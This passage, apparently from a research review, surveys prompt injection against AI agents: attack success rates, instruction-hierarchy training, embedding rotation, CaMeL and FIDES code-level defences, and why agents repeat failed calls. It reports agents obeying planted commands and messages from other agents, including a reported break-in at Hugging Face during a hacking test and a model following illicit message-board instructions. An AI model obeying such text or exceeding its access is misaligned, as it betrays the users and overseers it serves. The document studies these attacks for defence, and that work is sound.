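The likely reason is that agents are more vulnerable in some situations than in others. Suppose an agent falls for 5% of attempts in one tenth of its tasks and none in the rest. Its average rate is 0.5%, but after 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has succeeded in only about 10% of tasks, rather than the 39% expected if every task had the average rate. If a firm's invoice work were among the vulnerable tasks, an attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed there, despite the low average. In the competition, participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

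The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures. Successes in the competition accumulated at a roughly steady pace against every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. A fixed test set understates what an adaptive attacker can achieve, because its attacks don't change when they fail.

The same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on another because models sample their output. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again, but many failed. A single failure therefore does not prove that an attack is harmless.

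### What developers report for newer models

Developers publish test results in the system card they release with a model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. On a benchmark of indirect injections from Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with up to 15. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among models from other companies, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0%.

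OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses attacks from Gray Swan, which selected 1,810 from its 2026 competitions. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Opus 5's rate of 2.0% in Anthropic's card and Astra's 8.5% in OpenAI's don't reliably show that Opus 5 is about four times as hard to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two tests must have differed in some way that affects the results. Comparisons within each card are safer. In OpenAI's card, Astra's rate was about two thirds lower than its predecessor's, and in Anthropic's, Opus 5's rate was a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

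OpenAI also attacked Astra with its own automated system, GPT-Red. These indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra and 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the other GPT-5.6 models.

The number of attempts alone does not explain the gap between 0.21% and Gray Swan's 8.5%, because 15 independent attempts at 0.21% would give only about 3%. OpenAI trains its models against attacks from GPT-Red, which may partly explain the lower figure. The two tests also used different scenarios, which could account for some of the difference.

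Rates vary just as widely with the kind of work the agent does. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment without additional safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% rate only to 57.1%.

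Safeguards lowered the share of attempts that hijacked Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% when the model was browsing the web with its reasoning mode on, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The same model scored 0.5% for single attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, but someone who saw only that score would have little idea how vulnerable the browser agent was without safeguards.

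The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no failures for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the true failure rate could still be up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit would apply only to attackers like those in the test.

### What makes models hard to compare

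Reflection Team (2026), in *Beam Model Technical Report*, give a more detailed account of such limits. Beam is an open-weight model from the company Reflection. The team planted a single fixed message, posing as the user, in tool results and counted how often each model carried out the attacker's goal. They adapted two existing benchmarks to run in their own harness, with 949 attacked episodes per model in the first and 560 in the second. With no defensive instructions in the prompt, the results included:

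| Model | Attack success, first benchmark | Attack success, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% |

One fixed message redirected Inkling 1T in more than two fifths of episodes, so low rates are not universal among recent models. Nemotron 3 Ultra completed only 21.7% of the second benchmark's tasks when nobody was attacking it, and the Reflection Team point out that its low rate partly reflects not acting at all. The team report no successful attacks on DeepSeek in these episodes, which does not rule out success with other attacks or in other environments. Because the team used their own harness, their scores are not comparable with published scores on the original benchmarks.

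Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, an automated system that tries many approaches in up to 200 attempts per scenario. The indirect injection scenarios came from 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents. Individual attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts could still succeed in most scenarios. The same model can therefore look secure when measured by the share of attempts that succeed, but vulnerable when measured by the share of scenarios broken at least once.

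Shade's developers had trained it against Claude models, so its attacks may work better against some models than others. A run recorded with one model can also produce unexpected behaviour when replayed on another. For both reasons, the Reflection Team advise caution when comparing models. Using an outside tester removes the concern that a developer is evaluating its own model, but it does not make the test equally hard for every model.

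### Evidence from outside the tests

Security researchers have repeatedly demonstrated indirect injection against products in everyday use. Dziemian and colleagues cite a series of demonstrations from 2024 and 2025, several by Johann Rehberger. These show that an attack can work on a real product, but calculating how often agents obey hostile messages would also require knowing how many they read without obeying. Success rates from tests do not provide that real-world rate either. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in production, which also depends on how often anyone attacks and what the agent has permission to do.

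Agents may also obey text from other agents. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's investigation documented communication between the agents. Based on these observations, OpenAI built a test in which an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board, where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate. The test also doesn't establish that messages caused the break-in, since agents working on the same problem could have chosen the same target independently.

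## Keeping instructions and data apart

Developers can intervene at three points between a planted command and the action it calls for. They can train the model to rank its sources, mark each token's source in the model's internal representation of it, or use ordinary code to restrict what untrusted text can affect. The last two methods use source information that the harness always has, because it fetched the text.

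### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on an explicit ranking of sources, the instruction hierarchy. System messages came first, then user messages, then tool results, and OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a procedure. Let B(0) be the set of all possible responses. Take the roles in order, from system down to tool, and let C(i) be the responses that role i's instructions allow. Then

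B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i), if at least one response is in both sets

B(i) = B(i−1), otherwise

Suppose the invoice agent's system prompt requires it to ask before paying more than 500 euros, the owner asks it to pay the week's invoices, and an email demands that it pay 700 euros immediately, without asking. No response satisfies all three, so the procedure drops the email's demand and keeps the other two instructions.

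Read literally, the procedure would keep an emailed request for the agent to send the firm's price list to a new address, as long as the request conflicted with nothing the developer or the owner had said. Guo and colleagues presumably do not intend this, since they also class tool results as untrusted. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) applies a stricter standard, under which a tool result supplies information but has no authority to issue new instructions, even when obeying them would leave the user's task intact.

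Training a model to follow the hierarchy is difficult for three reasons. A model may fail a training example because the task was hard, not because it ranked the sources wrongly. If an LLM grades the answers, it can make mistakes that the model in training may learn to exploit. A model can also score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI designed their training set to address these problems. The tasks are easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, and a short Python program grades each answer. The set also includes requests that only look forbidden, and a model fails if it refuses them.

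A second model, with its safety guardrails removed, writes the conflicting messages during training. It drafts a message, tests it on the current version of the model in training, reads the grader's verdict and revises the message until it runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that passed more likely. The attacking model never changes, but its attacks get harder as training goes on because it tests each draft against a stronger version of the model in training.

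Guo and colleagues applied this training to GPT-5-Mini. Higher is better throughout:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 hierarchy tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 (public injection test) | 88% | 91% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 83% | 83% |
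| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 46% | 40% |

Resistance to injection improved by 56 points on the internal test but by only 3 on CyberSecEval 2, partly because GPT-5-Mini already did well on CyberSecEval 2. A reader who saw only the internal result would expect far too much. The quality of ordinary conversation fell slightly, with no loss of scientific knowledge.

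Training on the requests that only look forbidden made the model better overall, though a robustness score alone would not have shown this. When Guo and colleagues left them out, average robustness rose slightly, to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models. Those who succeeded at a given task shared a bounty, usually $510. Attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained model, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). A second model that checked the answers for violations reduced the rate to 7.1%. The tasks were of the same 19 types used in training, so these figures are weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind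 of conflict. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker against the finished model, and the attacker's success rate kept rising as its training continued.

### Where trained hierarchies still break

McCauley and colleagues, at the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. The best configuration complied with the hierarchy 97.8% of the time and the worst 32.9%. On average, models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request in 84.6% of cases, but followed the user's request over conflicting text in a tool result in only 69.6%. Some models did well on the first kind of conflict but poorly on the second, which is the kind that matters for an agent reading email.

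The averages also don't show which requirements models broke. When the conflicting commands came from users, models were worst at obeying limits on which tools they could call. When the commands came from tool results, several models were better at resisting unauthorised actions than changes to the language or facts of their answer. An invoice agent with this profile might refuse to send money to a stranger, yet follow an instruction in an email to leave an overdue invoice out of its report. Adding warnings about tool results to the system prompt helped some models, though the benefit also depended on how the attacker delivered the command.

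Even a perfectly trained ranking of four roles would leave many conflicts undecided. If the owner and a bookkeeper send the invoice agent conflicting instructions, the ranking can't settle the conflict because both are users. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could follow a finer ranking supplied in the prompt. They attached a privilege number to each instruction and told the model that lower numbers take priority. The 853 tasks had up to 12 levels, and none of the instructions was a disguised attack. Leading models of spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, passed only about 40% of the tasks.

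That score partly reflects strict marking, since missing a single requirement failed the whole task. Tasks in the half of the benchmark that tests general instruction-following had about 13 requirements in force on average. A model that met each of 13 requirements 93% of the time, independently, would pass only 39% of such tasks. Two other results are stronger evidence of a problem with ranking. Accuracy fell as Zhang and colleagues added privilege levels while keeping the tasks otherwise equally difficult. Changing only the format of the privilege labels lowered the performance of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%, even though the ranking was the same.

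A developer can also impose a ranking of instructions on a finished model without training it. A transformer stores numbers called value vectors for each token it reads, and uses them when processing later tokens. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, enlarge these vectors for the privileged instruction and shrink them for the conflicting one, in the parts of the model where the wrong instruction dominates. In one test on Llama-3.1-70B, this raised obedience to the system prompt from 4.9% to 92.0%. Something outside the model has to specify which two passages conflict and which should win. The method works just as well with the ranking reversed, and Zeng and colleagues used it to make models favour an intern's instruction over a chief executive's.

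### Giving data its own embedding

A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "pay" has the same embedding in the owner's request as in a stranger's email, and the model has to work out the difference from the surrounding text. In ASIDE, the altered architecture whose separation scores appeared earlier, the harness labels every stretch of text as instruction or data. The model then rotates the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees before processing it further, so the same word has different embeddings in instructions and in data.

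In two dimensions, the rotation is

(x, y) → (−y, x)

If "pay" has the embedding (3, 1) in an instruction, it has the embedding (−1, 3) in data. The two vectors have the same length and are at right angles. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so ASIDE divides them into pairs and rotates each pair the same way. The rotation loses no information and adds no parameters to learn. An attacker can fill an email with imitation role tags but cannot stop the rotation, because the harness applies it to everything from the mailbox.

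A model that has never seen rotated embeddings needs some training to use them. Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions with answers, and no attacks. They then compared the result with a standard model that had the same training. Four of their six models show how varied the effect was. The attacks here tried to make the model print the word "hacked":

| Model | Separation score, standard | Separation score, ASIDE | Attack success, standard | Attack success, ASIDE |
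|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 81.0% | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 80.9% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.8% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45.3% | 71.4% | 47.0% | 8.1% |

Separation improved on every model, but this did not make these attacks less successful on Llama 2 7B. Qwen 3 showed a large improvement, but its size is uncertain because the attack success rate for the standard version varied widely over three runs (a standard deviation of 29 points). Averaged over all six models, attack success fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on this test, and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another that hid commands in emails, web pages and tables.

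Most of the models lost little usefulness. The exception was Mistral 7B, which had the largest gain in separation but whose utility score fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to an unreliable measure, since Mistral did slightly better on a second test of usefulness. The drop is still a reason to discount Mistral's gain in separation, as it was with Gemma-2B.

Zverev and colleagues ran the causal test that the role-confusion research lacked. They gave the planted command ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, without changing its text, and the model carried it out almost twice as often. This shows that the internal marking causes some of the resistance to planted commands in a model trained this way. Whether perceived role works similarly in ordinary models remains open.

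Zverev and colleagues also have some evidence for choosing 90 degrees. They tried eight angles up to 180 degrees on Qwen 3, and separation peaked at 90. An earlier design by other researchers added a learned offset to data embeddings instead of rotating them, but it did not consistently improve separation.

ASIDE has not been tested in anything like the invoice agent's loop. Every experiment used one instruction with one piece of data, on models of at most 13 billion parameters. An agent's context also contains the model's own earlier output, which may paraphrase a supplier's claim, and it is not obvious whether to label that output as instruction or data. Zverev and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

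### Letting code control the consequences

The remaining approach is to assume that untrusted text may mislead the model, and to limit the damage. It builds on a design by the programmer Simon Willison that uses two models: a privileged model that can plan and request tool calls but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns this design into a complete system. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the week's invoices, it might write:

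```
for email in read_mailbox("this week"):
    bill = quarantined_model(email, "supplier, amount")
    supplier = look_up(bill.supplier)
    if supplier.approved and bill.amount <= 500:
        pay(supplier.account, bill.amount)
    else:
        message_owner(bill)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter also tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it passes the tags to a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call.

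The email that claims an exemption for its 480-euro invoice now has little influence on what the agent does. Its text reaches only the quarantined model, which returns a supplier's name and an amount. The supplier is not on the list, so the program messages the owner. The program has no code for handling exemptions, and the email cannot add any. A command to forward the firm's passwords would fail for the same reason.

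An attacker can still influence the values inside a valid program. Suppose the program took the account number from the email as well, and a stranger sent an invoice in an approved supplier's name but with the stranger's own account number. The program would run as written and pay the stranger. A policy can prevent this by requiring that account numbers come from the firm's own records, and the interpreter can use the source tag to enforce that policy. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a similar case, in which CaMeL blocks a planted change to a recipient's address.

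*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies the same idea to the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. When the system combines data, the result is labelled trustworthy only if every input was, and only people who may read all the inputs may read it. If the owner and the bookkeeper may read one file, and the owner and the accountant another, only the owner may read a summary of both.

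In an ordinary loop, reading one email from a stranger would make the whole context untrustworthy, and the policy would block payments for the rest of the run. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool unread, or have a quarantined model extract an answer in a fixed format, such as a number. Either way, the stranger's sentences stay out of the main model's context.

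### The price in completed tasks

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks and prompt injections. But when the policy checks were turned off, every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks.

The machinery itself lowers utility, because the model has to work with variables whose contents it can't see. With the checks off, FIDES had 6.3% lower utility than a basic agent. With the checks on for both agents, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent using GPT-4o and 16% more using o1, because hiding the untrusted text kept more actions permissible. Neither comparison measures the full loss of utility from security, which would require comparing FIDES with its checks on to an unprotected agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call CaMeL's loss of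 utility comparatively modest and expect it to shrink as models get better at writing programs.

Some tasks suffer much more than others, which an average hides. This design suits paying invoices because the steps are known in advance. It does not suit "Do whatever the landlord's email asks", because the privileged model cannot plan the steps without reading the email, and reading it would let the landlord's wording influence the plan. Costa and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to complete the tasks in a to-do list.

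Someone also has to write the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without any, partly because choosing among the many possible policies would have been arbitrary, but a firm has to choose. CaMeL's guarantee covers only one agent at a time, and can fail when one agent passes untrusted text to another as part of a request.

No policy can verify that a statement is true. If an approved supplier bills 480 euros for goods it never delivered, the invoice is the firm's only record of the amount. Rejecting all amounts from emails would block every payment, so the policy has to accept them, including this one. Tracking sources would help only if the firm had an independent source, such as a delivery record, to compare with the invoice. An untrusted value can also determine which of the program's branches runs. A supplier who splits a 700-euro bill into two of 350 avoids triggering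 the question to the owner without planting any command.

### Is perfect prevention impossible?

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, the June 2026 paper whose measurements appeared earlier, offers a proof that no amount of training can perfectly prevent injection in ordinary models. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* defines its goal as follows. Let s be the trusted instructions, and let u and u′ be two untrusted texts with the same meaning. Then the model should satisfy

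control(s + u) = control(s + u′)

where "control" covers decisions such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. An invoice in plain text and the same invoice in an unusual encoding should lead to the same decision.

The theorem applies to models that meet three conditions. They process trusted and untrusted text through the same computation, they have no unforgeable mechanism that keeps the two from mixing, and their control decisions come out of that computation. The proof then has two main parts. The first concerns how well anything could identify a text's source from the model's internal representations. With equal numbers of trusted and untrusted examples, the lowest possible error rate is

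error = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two sets of representations have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap. A distance of 0.8 would mean at least 10% errors in telling the two sets apart. Since "the" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, the distance between raw embeddings must be below 1.

That is correct for a token in isolation, but a model reads tokens in context. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that the distributions still overlap when representations include context. It supports this assumption with measured distances between the two kinds of text, but that measure can stay below its maximum even when two distributions do not overlap. The paper also argues that attackers can forge the markers between messages, but they cannot forge the reserved tokens that Edelman and colleagues described. So shared embeddings alone do not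 make the source unrecoverable.

The second part is about training. The same content can be worded in endless ways, and training covers only finitely many of them, so correct behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. This is also true, but it does not follow that the model must fail on some untested wording, as the proof concludes. The model could handle every wording correctly even though training can't guarantee that it will.

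A counterexample that shows the gap is an ordinary model that has learned to refer every invoice to the owner, whatever the email contains. Its decisions never depend on wording, so it meets the paper's goal perfectly despite its shared embeddings. It would be a poor invoice agent, but the theorem's impossibility claim covers useless models too. Some of the paper's assumptions might exclude such a model, but the paper states that its main result does not need them.

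The goal is also different from resisting injection. A model could satisfy it by obeying every planted command in every wording. It could also violate the goal without any attack succeeding, for example if it paid a legitimate invoice in plain text but asked the owner about the same invoice in an odd encoding. So even a valid proof that models must violate this goal would not show that some attack must work.

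The paper is only partly right to place ASIDE outside its theorem on the grounds that ASIDE provides the unforgeable separation ordinary models lack. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so the same word has different embeddings in instructions and in data, and the argument from shared embeddings no longer applies. This label can't be forged, but instructions and data then pass through the same layers, and nothing forces the model to treat the rotated tokens only as data. In Zverev and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer, yet more than a quarter of the "hacked" attacks still succeeded on average. The argument about finite training applies to ASIDE just as it does to ordinary models.

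CaMeL and FIDES are more clearly outside the theorem, because external code makes the final decision about each tool call. Their quarantined models are still ordinary models that an email can fool.

The argument still supports a weaker claim, that passing any number of tests cannot establish that a trained model is immune to injection. Training can still reduce the problem, and according to the paper, imperfect defences remain worthwhile. Guo and colleagues cut the success rate of paid attackers by about two thirds without changing the architecture. For the invoice agent, a policy in code can rule out payments to accounts that are not in the firm's records, but training and rotated embeddings can only make it less likely that a planted sentence distorts the summary the owner reads.

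## Why an agent repeats a call that has just failed

When the invoice agent resends its misdated payment, the bank's error message is already in the context, so missing memory can't explain the repeat. Whatever caused the first mistake may also have caused the second, or the record of the first may have made the second more likely. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how often an agent would make mistakes if its past errors didn't influence it.

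### A constant error rate

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, each step is independent of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake. It then completes n steps without an error with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set this equal to a chosen success rate s and solve for the length of the task:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

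H is the number of steps the agent can complete with probability s. Some values, rounded to whole steps:

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps completed half the time (s = 0.5) | Steps completed nine times in ten (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, although the gain looks small on a test of single steps. The formula assumes that agents never correct their mistakes, but they sometimes do. Its most important assumption here is that p stays the same throughout the task.

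### Accuracy falls when the history contains mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption by giving a model a dictionary of five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out known steps.

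Each turn was scored separately from the ones before it, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. If the model's last total was 40 and the next word was worth 7, 47 counted as correct even if the 40 should have been 41.

Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy per turn would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

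Longer runs have longer contexts and more mistakes in them. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every past answer was correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as planted errors increased.

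The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because much of a model's training consists of predicting the likeliest continuation of a text, and a history full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a plausible continuation. Alternatively, the models may work on each turn afresh because the context no longer contains the reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

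If training made these models robust, they should also be robust on other tasks. If they were safe only because they ignored their earlier answers, they may lose that protection on tasks that require looking back at those answers, such as correcting a rejected payment.

Other remedies had mixed results. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking them to recheck the running total at each turn helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked well because a running total depends on nothing older, but an invoice agent limited to recent turns would soon lose the owner's instructions from Tuesday.

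Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks, and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. These figures are weak evidence, because an agent may repeat a mistake when the original cause is still there, and nobody can rule that out by reading a log.

### Measuring the effect of one failed call

A running total also lacks something that agents normally get, which is an error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured what happens when a harness records a failed tool call along with its error. Let C be the context before the attempt, a the call that fails and e the error message. The corrective gain is

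G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + (a, e))

G is the log-probability that the agent writes a call before the failure is on record, minus the log-probability that it writes the same call afterwards. The record makes a repeat less likely if G is positive and more likely if G is negative. Harnesses keep a record because they are meant to make repeats less likely.

Recording a failure does two things: it puts the text of the call into the context, where the model can copy it, and it reports that the call failed. To separate them, Gumaan also scored the call after a neutral reply n, which acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure:

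copying = log π(a | C + (a, n)) − log π(a | C)

meaning = log π(a | C + (a, e)) − log π(a | C + (a, n))

−G = copying + meaning

With invented numbers for the invoice agent's misdated payment:

| What the context contains | Log-probability of the misdated call | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt yet | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| The call and a neutral reply | −1.9 | 15% |
| The call and the bank's error | −1.5 | 22% |

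Here G is −2.5, of which copying accounts for 2.1 and meaning for 0.4. If the model had learned from the error, the meaning term would be negative. The record would help only if that term were larger in size than the copying term.

Gumaan built a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Fixed rules turned correct calls into failing ones, for example by leaving out an argument or writing a date the way a person would. All six models therefore faced the same mistakes. The models were small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

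All six became more likely to write the failed call again. The average change was 1.03 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), which multiplies the probability of each token by about 2.8. Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. Among these four, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. The correct call shares most of its text with the failed one, so it also became more likely, but by much less.

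Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term was small and made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because an error message has to name the tool and the argument again. In a second set of tests, three of the models repaired short Python programs and received real error messages from the interpreter. There the meaning term was slightly negative, so the models did use some of the information in the errors, but the copying term was about 61 times as large. The total effect per token was about the same as in the office tests.

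When the record was changed on two of the models, the text of the call affected repetition far more than the error message's information about it, which fits this account. Shortening the error message or adding a hint about the right argument made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call inside the message made a repeat more likely by 0.71 nats, and recording the same failure twice made it more likely by 3.33 nats.

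However, the models did not make these mistakes themselves. Before the failure appeared in the history, the failing call was not the most likely output for any of the six models in any test. An agent's real mistakes are usually calls it was already likely to make. The rise from 0.06 to 0.54 shows what can happen when a model's history contains an unlikely mistake, but it may not apply to mistakes that were likely from the start.

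### Changing what the harness records

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act for itself on 24 office tasks, with at most six steps for each. The model always chose the likeliest next token, a method called greedy decoding. The runs compared several ways of handling a failed call:

| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failed call |
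|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% |
| Also instructs the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Describes the failure without quoting the call | 33% | 16% |
| Keeps the record but blocks the exact string | 42% | 8% |
| Describes the failure and blocks the string | 33% | 7% |
| Deletes the attempt | 33% | 80% |

The harness can write a description such as "attempt 1 failed: an argument was badly formatted" from its own error codes, without another call to the model. In the earlier measurements on six models, such descriptions removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well on the models that Gumaan tried it on, so the benefit came from leaving out the failed call, not from the explanation. In the free runs, repeats fell from 31% to 16%, but this could have been due to chance.

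The evidence on blocking repeated calls is stronger. The harness keeps a list of failed calls, and whenever the model is one token away from completing one of them, the harness sets the probability of that token to zero. This cut repeats from 31% to 8%, but the model did not solve more tasks. In one run, the model tried to save a file with a badly formed argument. Unable to send the same call again, it kept the bad argument and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The run made no progress, even though it contained no exact repeats.

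Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition, either here or in the probability measurements. The instruction leaves the failed call in the context. Yet the model solved 58% of tasks with the instruction and 42% without it, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Gumaan does not claim to know why.

No method that clearly reduced repetition also increased the number of solved tasks. A model of this size has other problems, and 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call. A description can also leave out information the model needs. If the invoice agent had mistyped one digit of an account number, "an argument was wrong" would not help it much without the number it had typed.

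### Why deleting the attempt made things worse

Agents repeated failed calls 2.6 times as often when the harness deleted the failed attempt from the input. Without that record, a stateless model receives exactly the input that led to the mistake, and under greedy decoding it produces the same output.

The 80% figure is close to the worst possible. In a six-step run where the first call succeeds and the other five are the same failing call, four of the five failures are repeats, which is 80%. Gumaan prints a run like this. Missing memory causes the repetition in this run, because the harness has deleted the only evidence that the call failed.

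The comparison also qualifies the paper's main finding. When the model made its own mistakes, the repeat rate was 31% with the standard record of the call and its error, and 80% when the harness kept nothing. This record can make an unlikely mistake more likely, but it was still much better than no record.

Most agents sample their output instead of always taking the most likely token, so after a deletion the chance of repeating the call is π(a | C), the same as it was the first time. If the record stays, the chance is π(a | C + (a, e)). Deletion therefore leads to fewer repeats whenever G is negative, and Gumaan measured a negative G on all six small models. Deletion still wouldn't help much with a mistake the model makes 70% of the time from a clean start.

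### Yang's case for a clean restart

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the context before every retry, on the basis of a model of whole attempts. Each attempt consists of T steps, and all of them must succeed. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε0. Every later attempt takes place in a context that contains a failure, and its steps fail with a higher probability, ε1. The chances that a whole attempt succeeds are then

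p0 = (1 − ε0)^T for the first attempt

p1 = (1 − ε1)^T for each later attempt

and the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

P(K) = p0 + (1 − p0) × [1 − (1 − p1)^(K−1)]

If the harness clears the context each time, every attempt succeeds with probability p0, and the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p0)^K. A clean restart is always better in this model, but only because Yang assumes that ε1 is higher than ε0. Data are needed to establish whether real agents behave this way.

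Yang uses published results for Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. Verdent solved 76.1% of the tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 76.1% chance of success, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang explains the shortfall by setting p1, the chance that a retry succeeds, to 0.113. If each attempt has eight steps, this means that the error rate per step rose from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on retries.

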